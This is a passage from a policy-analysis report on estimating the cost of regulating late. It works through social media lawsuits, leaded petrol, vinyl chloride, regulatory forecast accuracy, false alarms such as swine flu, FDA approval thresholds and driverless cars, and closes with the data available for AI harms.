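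More than 1,200 school districts are also suing social media companies for the cost of dealing with distracted and distressed pupils. Calvert quotes a study that estimates their combined claims at nearly $500 billion. That averages about $400 million per district, not far below the fund that Biedscheid thought sufficient for the whole of New Mexico. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers chose Breathitt County, Kentucky, as the first test case and scheduled jury selection for June 2026. To reach a figure, jurors in these cases must separate the effects of social media from those of everything else in pupils' lives, then divide the blame among the platforms. The claims also overlap with those of states and families. If a state's fund and a district's claim both cover the same school counsellor, adding the two counts that cost twice.

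### What trials are good for

Each side in a lawsuit chooses its own experts, so their estimates should not be treated as independent. The true cost need not lie midway between them, because each side can shift the midpoint by choosing a more extreme figure. Cross-examination does, however, expose assumptions that a published report may leave unstated, as it did with the $3.7 billion figure. A judge's finding of causation also need not establish the size of an effect. New Mexico's courts, for example, treat something as a cause if it contributes to a harm in combination with other causes, which supports holding Meta liable without showing how much of the harm it caused.

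The most valuable product of these cases is probably the evidence that companies must hand over before trial, through *discovery*. Independent researchers usually have to ask people how much time they spend online, whereas Meta has logs. Ward used the company's records to show that an average of 180,116 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024. Other internal data showed that the heaviest 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on it. According to an internal presentation from 2022, 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. A 2019 document reported that 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.

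Numbers from lawsuits would help with the parts of a cost estimate that are now guesses, such as how many children use a product heavily and how its design affects them. Some would also help estimate what regulation would cost companies. *Teens Worth $270 Each To Facebook, NM Jury Hears* (Salvatore, 2026) reports a marketing professor's testimony that Meta had valued young teenagers at $270 each to Facebook, which is a starting point for estimating what a company would lose if a rule kept them off. But lawyers pick the documents that help their case, and internal studies rarely show what would have happened to the same children without the product.

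Both outcomes may widen access to such data. The New Mexico judgment requires Meta to maintain its research tools and lets university review boards decide who may use them. The 47-state settlement sets up an independent research foundation, which Meta says it will supply with data from users who agree to share it, according to CyberInsider. Teenagers who agree may differ from those who refuse, so these records will not show how all young users behave.

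## Could the cost have been estimated in time?

Teenagers had been using Instagram for over a decade by the time the New Mexico court put a price on the harm to them. A regulator deciding whether to act on a new product has almost none of the evidence that comes from years of use. Late regulation counts as a mistake only if officials could have known at the time that waiting would probably cost more than acting.

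In *Applying Cost-Benefit Analysis to Past Decisions*, Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey (2004) asked what cost-benefit analysis would have recommended for three American decisions of the 1960s and 1970s that most people now regard as successes. They concluded that it would have given the wrong answer in all three cases. They wrote the paper for the Center for Progressive Regulation (later the Center for Progressive Reform), and a law journal published a version the next year. They oppose making rules pass a cost-benefit test, but they based their argument on the test's own methods and the information available when officials decided.

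### Leaded petrol: the rule came before the data

In 1925 a panel of experts had seven months to decide whether leaded petrol was safe. The panel found more lead in the blood of chauffeurs and garage workers but no illness, and saw no good grounds for a ban. For decades afterwards the lead industry paid for most of the research on lead, so there was little evidence that might have justified a rule.

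The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA control any fuel additive that "will endanger the public health". In December 1973 the agency ordered large refineries to remove about 80% of the lead from petrol by 1979, and small ones to do so by 1982. It admitted that it had not quantified the benefits and that the evidence linking lead in the air to lead in blood was not conclusive. The courts upheld the rule, ruling that the EPA could act on a risk without proof of past harm.

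From 1976 to 1980, the federal health survey recorded that children's blood lead fell as the lead in petrol fell. Around the same time, Herbert Needleman published a study linking children's lead levels to their IQ. The Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol in 1982, but a public outcry stopped it. The following year, new managers at the EPA asked its economists to analyse a further cut.

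In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues used the survey to predict the effects of lowering the limit from 1.10 to 0.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. They estimated the cost by running a model of the refining industry under each limit and taking the difference. They predicted that the rule would keep 172,000 children below 25 µg/dL in 1986, and estimated that this would save $3,500 per child in medical care and extra teaching. The table shows their results for that year.

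| Effect of the rule in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and extra teaching | +600 |
| Less wear on vehicles | +914 |
| Better fuel economy | +187 |
| Less pollution from cars whose catalytic converters lead would have ruined | +222 |
| Extra cost of refining | −608 |
| Net benefit | 1,316 |
| Lower blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | +5,897 |
| Net benefit including blood pressure | 7,213 |

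Most of the blood pressure benefit came from 5,160 avoided deaths, valued at $1 million each. The EPA published the figure but did not rely on it because the underlying studies were so new.

This analysis comes close to calculating the cost of delay in advance. It specifies a rule and a starting date and subtracts the rule's cost, so it implies that postponing the 1986 limit by a year would have cost about $1.3 billion, or $7.2 billion with blood pressure benefits included. In its press release *EPA Sets New Limits on Lead in Gasoline* (1985), EPA promised savings of about $6 billion by 1992, which matches the sum of the yearly figures without blood pressure benefits, discounted at 10%.

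Defenders of cost-benefit analysis often cite this case as proof that the method can favour strict rules. Ackerman and colleagues reply that the analysis depended on the earlier rule, because economists could measure how blood lead responded to petrol only after the EPA had removed most of the lead. They write that if the agency had waited in 1973 for an analysis showing net benefits, "we might still be waiting now."

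That overstates how much depended on the survey. Savings on maintenance and fuel alone came to $1.1 billion in 1986, nearly twice the cost of refining, so the 1985 rule would have passed a cost-benefit test even with no health benefits. The survey was also not the only possible source of evidence. By 1985 researchers had traced petrol lead into people's blood by altering its isotopes, an experiment that did not require anyone to regulate petrol first.

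An analyst in 1973 could also have calculated how much benefit the rule needed to justify its cost. The EPA expected it to add less than 0.1 cent to the cost of a gallon of petrol. Americans burned about 100 billion gallons a year, so the rule would have cost under $100 million a year, or about $220 million in 1983 prices. At the later value of $3,500 per child, it had to protect roughly 60,000 children a year to be worthwhile. The EPA later expected a smaller cut in lead to protect 172,000. Nobody could have proved in 1973 that the rule would protect 60,000 children, and the industry would have said it would protect none. But the calculation would have shown how little harm leaded petrol had to be doing for the rule to be worthwhile.

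### Vinyl chloride: one worker in seven

The same backward calculation gives a much less favourable result for vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In January 1974, B.F. Goodrich announced that three of its PVC workers had died of angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer. Within months, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) knew of at least 13 cases across the industry. Plants could legally expose workers to short bursts of 500 parts per million. In one experiment, 200 mice breathed 50 parts per million for eleven months, and half of them died.

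OSHA had no data on how lower doses affected people, so it could not draw a dose-response curve. The cancer took about 20 years to develop, and officials had not located about three-quarters of the most heavily exposed workers. OSHA nevertheless cut the limit to 1 part per million in October 1974, close to the lowest level it thought the industry could achieve.

The best forecast available to OSHA put the total cost of compliance at $1 billion, which Ackerman and colleagues converted to about $200 million a year. They divided this by the value of a life to find how many deaths the rule had to prevent each year to justify its cost. They used two values: $1.81 million, the EPA's 1990s figure in 1974 prices, and $200,000, which government agencies used in the early 1970s and Ford adopted in its notorious analysis of the Pinto.

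| Discount rate over the 20-year lag | Deaths to prevent each year at $1.81 million | Deaths to prevent each year at $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 7% | 400 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 700 | 7,000 |

The industry employed about 7,100 people. At the 1970s value, one worker in seven would have had to die each year to justify the rule, even without discounting. At the 10% discount rate common at the time, almost the whole workforce would have had to die each year.

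The cost forecast was far too high. Within a year producers had a new process for stripping vinyl chloride out of the plastic, and later studies put the actual cost at between 7% and 25% of the forecast. At a tenth of the forecast, $20 million a year, the rule had to prevent only 11 deaths a year at the higher value of life. Ackerman and colleagues think 13 a year is a reasonable estimate of deaths from angiosarcoma, so the rule would have narrowly passed. At $200,000 a life it would have had to prevent 100 deaths a year, so either the inflated cost or the low value of life would have been enough to make it fail. A 3% discount rate raises the number needed at the higher value from 11 to 20, and the rule then passes only if the analyst also counts the lung, brain and other liver cancers that researchers later linked to the gas.

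### Carlin's reply

The third case concerns two dams the federal government wanted to build on the Colorado River, just above and below Grand Canyon National Park. In the 1960s, RAND Corporation economists calculated that nuclear plants could supply the same power slightly more cheaply, which helped persuade Congress to reject the dams. Nuclear plants finished after 1983 cost almost seven times what RAND had assumed, so Ackerman and colleagues say the analysis saved the canyon by mistake.

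Alan Carlin, one of those economists, had since moved to the EPA. In *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Carlin (2005) answered that suppliers in 1966 were offering complete nuclear plants at fixed prices, so a buyer could have had the power at that price whatever happened later. This is a fair defence of his first study but a weaker one of his 1967 revision, which had to estimate prices because suppliers had withdrawn those offers. The dispute is about forecasting the price of electricity, though, and neither RAND nor the government gave the canyon itself much value.

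Carlin accepted that an analysis in 1974 might have counted against the vinyl chloride rule, but denied that this would have blocked it. Most American environmental laws do not require a rule to pass a cost-benefit test, and the Clean Air Act generally did not let the EPA use economic efficiency as a criterion. An agency could therefore publish an unfavourable analysis and regulate anyway, and the public would know that it was acting without evidence that the benefits justified the costs. On lead, he thought that analysts in 1973 could have assumed plausible values for what they did not know. He argued that the method would probably have supported the right decision in every case, given what was later learned about benefits and costs.

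He also objected that Ackerman and colleagues used a 12% rate to spread the industry's vinyl chloride costs over time but lower rates for the deaths. The objection is correct but changes little. Spreading $1 billion over eight years gives their $200 million a year at 12% and about $142 million at 3%. At the higher value of life, the number of deaths needed falls from 200 to about 140, still more than ten times the 13 cases OSHA knew about.

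Carlin's point about the law is less reassuring in practice. President Reagan ordered agencies in 1981 to choose objectives that maximise net benefits, and courts have struck down financial rules because an agency failed to quantify their effects. An unfavourable official estimate would also have helped the companies that sued over the lead rule.

Other defenders of cost-benefit analysis cite its record at the EPA. The agency reviewed 15 of its own analyses and reported that they led to stricter rules as often as to looser ones. The analyses cost about $10 million to prepare and recommended improvements worth over $10 billion. But $6.7 billion of that came from the lead analysis, which fits the complaint that supporters of the method keep returning to one example. Ackerman and colleagues found the same pattern in a collection of twelve EPA case studies. Cost-benefit analysis was crucial to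 the decision in only two, which concerned lead in petrol and lead in drinking water.

Ackerman and colleagues make a persuasive argument against requiring a rule to show net monetary benefits before it can take effect. For a new hazard, that requirement favours delay, because analysts tend to leave out benefits they cannot measure while industry supplies estimates of the costs. It is a much weaker argument against doing the calculation at all. Working backwards from the cost would have supported the lead rule in 1973. For vinyl chloride, it would have shown that the decision depended on the industry's cost forecast and the monetary value placed on a life, both of which officials could have questioned. Ackerman and colleagues also chose three decisions that had turned out well, so their cases cannot show how often an analysis would have stopped a bad rule.

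### How official forecasts compare with outcomes

If forecasts usually overstated costs as much as the one for vinyl chloride did, officials could correct for this by lowering them. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson tested whether they do in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, a 1999 working paper that a journal published the next year. They compared forecasts with later measurements of cost for 25 rules, most of them American environmental or workplace safety rules, and treated a forecast as accurate if it fell within about 25% of the measured cost.

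| What regulators forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Regulators overestimated total costs six times as often as they underestimated them. But some of the rules cost less than forecast because they achieved less than planned. Industry spent much less than OSHA expected on its 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many plants did not comply. In such cases the forecast of benefits was too high as well. For the EPA's own rules, forecasts of the cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high.

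When unit costs were lower than forecast, the usual reason was technology that nobody had foreseen. In 1986 no company could produce the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially, yet from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioners instead of a CFC. Regulators also tend to base forecasts on proven equipment, because they may have to show a court that companies can comply. They often soften a rule after public comment without revising the cost estimate.

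Companies looked hard for substitutes during the two years in which American officials prepared the CFC rule, and Harrington and colleagues suspect that rules issued immediately would often have cost closer to the original forecast. An estimate that applies the low cost of a late rule to an earlier year will therefore overstate the cost of delay. The bias is smaller if the threat of a rule prompted the search, since an earlier threat might have prompted it sooner.

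Newer evidence is less lopsided. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarised nine studies that made 34 comparisons between forecasts and outcomes, and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. According to the Cato Institute, regulators overestimated benefits by at least 25% in 10 of 22 cases, underestimated them in six and were roughly right in the other six. A rule meant to keep salmonella out of eggs had no detectable effect on illness. Some forecasts were far too low. In 2013, the price of the credits that fuel companies must buy under the EPA's renewable fuel rule exceeded the forecast by as much as 1,400%. The credit price is an upper limit on what the rule added to fuel prices.

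These samples are small and not random. Researchers study rules with good data, and academics may prefer those with surprising results. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers peer-reviewed studies of only 13 significant EPA rules. Some surveys report the average ratio of forecast to actual cost, which can also mislead. If one forecast is double the actual cost and another is half, the average ratio is 1.25, even though the two errors are proportionally equal.

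Findings that regulators overestimate benefits can be consistent with the history of lead and vinyl chloride, where the harm proved worse than officials knew, because the two mostly concern different quantities. Many retrospective studies measure whether a rule cut pollution or changed behaviour as much as planned, and often it did not. They seldom check how much damage each unit of pollution does, an estimate that scientists raised for lead, vinyl chloride and fine particles after regulators had acted. For a new hazard, the error in estimating damage per unit can easily be larger than the error in predicting what the rule will achieve.

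Forecasts of what will happen without a new rule can be wrong too. When the EPA reset its limit on lead in petrol in 1982, it expected refiners to use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988. By 1985 it had raised that forecast to 35.7 billion, because one in six of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol was running on leaded. The error made the 1982 limit look more effective than it was.

### Leaving the benefits blank

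The EPA has since stopped estimating some of the benefits that its economists learned to calculate. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported in January that the agency was dropping these estimates when it sets air pollution limits. Jana Milford, an air-quality scientist who has served on the EPA's Science Advisory Board, describes the first results in *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). In January, the EPA issued weaker limits for gas turbines, including those that power data centres, than it had proposed a year earlier. It estimated the rule's cost to industry but only listed the health effects of the pollution. It did much the same when it proposed looser controls on plants that sterilise equipment with ethylene oxide, a carcinogen, and when it weakened the proposed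 limits for waste incinerators.

The agency said its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". Some of the uncertainty is real, because for smaller rules the EPA multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by an average benefit per ton, which assumes that new turbines will stand in the same sorts of places as old ones. But its analysis of the original turbine proposal already showed uncertainty with a low and a high figure, based on separate studies of 1.6 million adults and 68.5 million older people. Milford suggests also publishing the number of deaths and illnesses avoided, so that readers who dispute the dollar value placed on a life can still see the effect.

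Leaving out a rule's benefits makes the calculation useless for judging delay. It sets the harm prevented at zero, so the formula for the cost of delay gives only the cost of the rule with a minus sign, and waiting appears to save money however much damage the pollution does. Researchers outside government can supply some of the missing figures. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780 billion of damage through air pollution, on top of the lost climate benefits.

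Such gaps predate the EPA's change of policy. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) reports that 11 of 30 major federal rules reviewed in the 2023 fiscal year did not quantify either costs or benefits. Eric Posner, who had defended putting numbers on financial rules, and his colleague Jonathan Masur argue that missing figures can lead to too much regulation as well as too little. An agency that wants a rule can make the uncheckable claim that its unmeasured benefits exceed the known costs.

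## What the famous cases leave out: false alarms and the costs of acting early

Lead, asbestos and opioids are famous because they did great harm. Economists seldom estimate the cost of inaction on a hazard that never materialised, so nearly all published estimates concern warnings that proved true. Officials do not know whether a new warning will prove true when they receive it. Estimates based on the famous cases therefore exaggerate what governments would gain by acting early on warnings in general.

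### Counting only the disasters

The error of choosing cases by how they ended, then using them to judge an earlier decision, is called *selection on the outcome*. Its size depends on how many warnings come true, which few people have tried to count. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971 and found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book.

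The table applies that share, 58%, to 100 warnings. The other numbers are invented. An early rule costs $4 billion in every case, counting both compliance and the product's lost benefits.

| How the warning ended | Number | Harm an early rule prevents, each | Net gain, each | Net gain, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, and a disaster | 8 | $50 billion | +$46 billion | +$368 billion |
| True, but a modest hazard | 50 | $3 billion | −$1 billion | −$50 billion |
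| False | 42 | none | −$4 billion | −$168 billion |
| All warnings | 100 | | +$1.5 billion on average | +$150 billion |

A researcher who studied only the eight disasters would report an average gain of $46 billion, about thirty times the true average. Acting early is still worthwhile here, because the gains from those eight cases exceed the net losses from the other 92 rules. But if only four of the 58 true warnings had become disasters, early action would lose about $0.4 billion on average. A researcher cannot learn from disasters alone how many other warnings there were for each one.

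Officials don't have to treat all warnings alike. Mazur found that warnings were true more often when they reached the news as ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution than when they came from government officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity made no difference to how often they were true. These are only odds, and judging by source would have counted against Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT as a writer and a citizen. Mazur's cases were also all public controversies, so the share that prove true may be different among warnings that never became news.

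The selection of famous cases also leaves out some successes, because when regulators stop a hazard early, there is no disaster to study. Nobody knows how many such successes there are, and omitting them makes early action look less useful than it is.

### Four false alarms out of 88

The European Environment Agency knew that its 2001 histories were open to this objection. Its editors asked industry representatives for cases where precaution had proved unnecessary, but no suitable examples emerged. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called overreactions and checked each against the scientific literature.

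They accepted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had suspected a risk and imposed a measure to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. They sorted the cases as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
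| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture called for more maize planting because it expected a leaf disease to devastate the crop again, but the disease did much less damage that year. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans. The Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow irradiation, which kills bacteria in food. It withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and did not resume approvals until the 1980s.

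The response to swine flu was the most costly of the four. After twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill in January 1976, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because the vaccine might cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The pandemic never came. Federal and state agencies spent over $124 million, and lawsuits probably cost another $100 million.

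Yet the decision looks defensible given what officials knew. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, spending $135 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. Even at the final cost of around $225 million, the threshold was only about 6%. Both percentages would double if the vaccine prevented only half the loss. One scientific adviser had also suggested a cheaper option, making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed it.

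The count of four could reasonably be higher. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study classed uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as causes. The count could reach 36 if all 32 undecided cases proved harmless. The definition of a false alarm is also narrow, covering only risks that do not exist. A rule against a real but tiny hazard can cost ten times what it saves without counting as a false alarm. The 50 modest hazards in the invented example would not count either, although acting early on them loses money.

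A count limited to technologies that governments wrongly held back would include only saccharin and food irradiation, because the swine flu and maize decisions did not restrict a technology. Consumers' reluctance to buy irradiated food probably limited its use more than the FDA did.

These numbers don't measure the rate of false alarms, because the 88 cases are a sample of alleged false alarms, not of precautionary rules. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that critics of regulation have put forward many bad examples.

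The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, the closing chapter of the 2013 volume, argues that missing a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm, because officials can cancel a rule if further research exposes a false alarm, whereas a missed hazard may do irreversible damage. The argument is strong for chemicals that persist in the environment for generations. It is weaker when rules outlive the evidence for them, as with the saccharin warning, which Congress required in 1977 and did not remove until 2000. It is also weaker when a rule withholds something that saves lives, because the resulting deaths are irreversible too.

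### The price of approving drugs slowly

The best-developed research on acting too cautiously concerns medicines. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before the FDA could approve it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of that law in 1973, and *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) describes his method.

Peltzman projected from earlier trends in the drug market that companies would have introduced 41 new drugs a year without the law, compared with the 16 they actually introduced. The number of new American drugs also fell by 54% relative to Britain. The 25 missing drugs a year were a loss only if they would have worked, so he checked whether the law had mainly kept out useless ones. After the law, drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales than before, and new drugs as a group held on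 to their sales no better. He concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

This counterfactual extends a past trend, as economists did for the 2008 crisis, and discovery might have slowed anyway. The comparison with Britain makes that seem less likely. But an estimate from ordinary years is a poor guide to rare catastrophes. Thalidomide, for example, caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, while an FDA reviewer's refusal to hurry kept it off the American market.

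Mulligan also cites later work by Tomas Philipson and colleagues on 1992 reforms that charged drug companies fees and required the FDA to meet targets for reviewing their drugs. The researchers found that faster review brought large benefits to patients and companies with minimal loss of safety.

Mulligan's own example is the Covid-19 vaccine. He assumes 500,000 American deaths a year without a vaccine and a vaccine that prevents 90% of them, and he values each death at $2.1 million:

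0.5 years × 500,000 × 0.9 × $2.1 million = $0.47 trillion for a six-month delay

The value per death is low because it is adjusted for how many healthy years the people who died had left, about 4.1 on average compared with 19.1 for the general population. Without that adjustment, the value would be $9.8 million per death, and the delay would cost $2.2 trillion.

The calculation starts with a vaccine that worked. Like the famous cases of harm, it selects on the outcome, but in the opposite direction. Slow approval also protects people from products that fail, so a fair estimate of the gain from faster approval would average over the successes and the failures.

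### Weighing both errors

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, put a price on both mistakes. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. The three researchers calculated which threshold would do patients the least expected harm, disease by disease. The working paper of the same name by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the method. In simplified form:

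expected harm = ½ × N × (α × c₁ + β × c₂) + harm during the trial

Here N is the number of patients, α the chance of approving a useless drug and β the chance of rejecting a good one. c₁ is the harm to each patient from the side effects of a useless drug, and c₂ is the harm from going without a good one, both on a scale where 1 is death. The half comes from assuming that the drug is as likely to work as not. A larger trial lowers α and β, but it exposes more people to a possibly useless drug and makes everyone else wait longer for a good one.

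Montazerhodjat and Lo used national health statistics to set c₁ at 0.07 for all drugs and to estimate c₂ for 25 leading causes of death. The table gives five of their results.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of approving a useless drug (α) | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
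| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, missing a good drug harms each patient about ten times as much as approving a useless one, so a trial should accept a much higher chance of approving a useless drug and finish sooner. For prostate cancer, the conventional 2.5% limit on that chance is too lax. The 2019 version puts the best limit at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

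The high thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that half the drugs work. If only one in ten did, the same formula would put the threshold for pancreatic cancer at about 4%, not far from the present rule. A single severity score also leaves out many relevant factors. A model by Fernanda Bravo, Taylor Corcoran and Elisa Long, described in UCLA Anderson Review, includes 14 disease-specific factors, such as whether other treatments exist and whether a better one may arrive soon.

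The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 covers Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) calls the open use of such evidence the main advantage of the approach. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) expresses some disappointment that the first design method the FDA proposes still calibrates trials to the chance of approving a useless drug.

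### Waiting for near-perfect cars

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the research institute RAND, applies similar reasoning to driverless cars and compares two policies. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so keeping safer cars off the market leads to preventable deaths.

| | Allow early | Wait for near-perfection |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
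| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| Cars account for 80% of miles | after 40 years | after 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting to introduce self-driving cars leads to about 520,000 additional deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay. *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares introducing the cars early with waiting until they are 75% or 90% better than human drivers. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios.

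That unanimity depends largely on the assumption that the cars improve mainly by driving. In the early scenario they become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before they go on sale in the waiting scenario. If small test fleets and simulators could improve them as much, waiting would lead to far fewer deaths. RAND also acknowledges that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car was 10% safer than a person, so a regulator aiming for that standard might approve cars that were worse. Kalra warned that public anger over one crash could halt the industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right moment lay somewhere between the two policies. RAND disclosed that her spouse had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company and said this had no influence on the work.

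Neither scenario happened. Nobody sold such cars to the public in 2020, and companies instead introduced driverless taxis a few cities at a time. Waymo, the largest American operator, has reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This supports RAND's premise that the cars can be safer, but it does not show whether an earlier general release would have made them safer. Gradual introduction also gives regulators evidence before they commit themselves. A choice between two dates leaves out this option. The benefits that a rule delays matter for any useful technology, including advanced AI.

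### Judging the past with present knowledge

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was predictable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figure rose from 21% among people who were not told the result to 38% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. The effect remained even when people were asked to answer as if they had not heard the result.

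In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found the same bias in judgements about precautions. They asked one group whether a city should pay for protection against a possible flood, and 24% said yes. They told another group that the city had declined and a flood had followed, and 57% judged the city negligent.

This *hindsight bias* affects estimates of the cost of delay mainly through the choice of starting date. An analyst who knows that asbestos killed vast numbers of people will find the warnings of 1898 more convincing than an inspector did at the time. For its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency asked contributors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Fischhoff's results suggest that such instructions help little. A calculation that uses only figures available on the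 chosen date is a better safeguard, because others can check it. Examples include the break-even chance of a flu pandemic in 1976 and the number of children that the 1973 lead rule had to protect.

### The rule that nobody had to write

Real rules, including those meant to speed things up, often fall short of the imagined early rule, which has no loopholes and which everyone obeys. In 1984 Congress told the FDA to decide on each application to make a generic drug within 180 days. Mulligan notes that the law had no means of enforcement, and the FDA rarely met the deadline. In 2012 Congress let the agency charge companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers, yet the median approval time rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. An analyst who had calculated the benefits of the 1984 law by assuming compliance would have underestimated the median wait in 2015 by a factor of seven. Approvals later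 rose from 54 a month to 73, under a commissioner who made competition a priority and a new law that set priorities for reviewing applications.

Regulators who act early also know less about what to target. In the late 1970s American officials considered banning nitrites, which preserve meat but can form carcinogens in the body. A ban would have increased the risk of botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. Instead, the officials reduced the amount of nitrite and required an additive that blocks the carcinogens. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, the carcinogens were undetectable in nearly all bacon. A cost estimate should not assume that an early rule would have worked that well. The best basis for the estimate is the results of comparable real rules, such as Australia's age limit for social media, which at first reduced children's use only slightly.

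### Biases that cut across the methods

Most of the biases in the table make late regulation look more expensive than it was, but the net effect could still go the other way, because a single omission can outweigh the rest. The European Environment Agency notes that for lead, asbestos and radiation, scientists kept finding new kinds of harm and harm at lower doses. Early estimates for those hazards were far too low, but the Agency chose these cases partly because they ended badly.

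| Source of bias | Effect on the estimated cost of regulating late | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Studying only disasters | Too high as a guide to new warnings | Start from a list of warnings that someone compiled before the outcomes were clear |
| Missing the hazards that early rules prevented | Too low as a guide to new warnings | None that is reliable; case histories of early rules help a little |
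| Choosing the start date with hindsight | Too high | Use only evidence and prices available on that date |
| Using the total burden in place of the avoidable burden | Too high | State the alternative rule |
| Assuming a well-designed rule that everyone obeys | Too high | Apply compliance and results from comparable rules |
| Leaving out compliance costs and lost benefits | Too high | Subtract both, including lives that the product would have saved |
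| Ignoring substitution, as after OxyContin's reformulation | Usually too high | Measure total harm across all the substitutes |
| Leaving out harms that are unknown or hard to measure | Too low | Publish a range, and list the missing harms in physical units |
| Relying on industry forecasts of compliance costs | Usually too low | Compare earlier forecasts with actual costs |
| Mistaking correlation for cause | Usually too high | Use experiments or natural experiments |
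| Using poor measures of exposure | Usually too low | Take repeated measurements or use company records |
| Adding up harms that share a cause | Too high | Estimate what one rule would save with all others unchanged |
| Using a single discount rate or value of life | Either way | Show results for several values, and report deaths separately |

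## Advanced AI: harms and rules that can already be observed

General-purpose AI systems, which can write, program and hold conversations, have reached a huge number of people since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Campaigners for AI laws speak of the cost of inaction but seldom estimate it. In *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, neither defined the law it wanted nor estimated the loss from not having it. The methods researchers used for lead, opioids, social media and derivatives each need particular data, and only some of those data exist for AI.

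| Method | Data it needs | What exists for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up costs | Counts of harms due to AI and a price for each | Partial counts for fraud and data breaches |
| Trend comparison | A steady trend from before the product spread | Yearly fraud losses, with an unsteady earlier trend |
| Dose-response curve | Each person's exposure and the harm at each level | Usage logs that companies hold, but no accepted curve |
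| Randomised experiment | Volunteers who accept being assigned to use or avoid a product | Short trials of chatbots |
| Natural experiment | Similar places with and without a rule | One four-week ban and several new laws |
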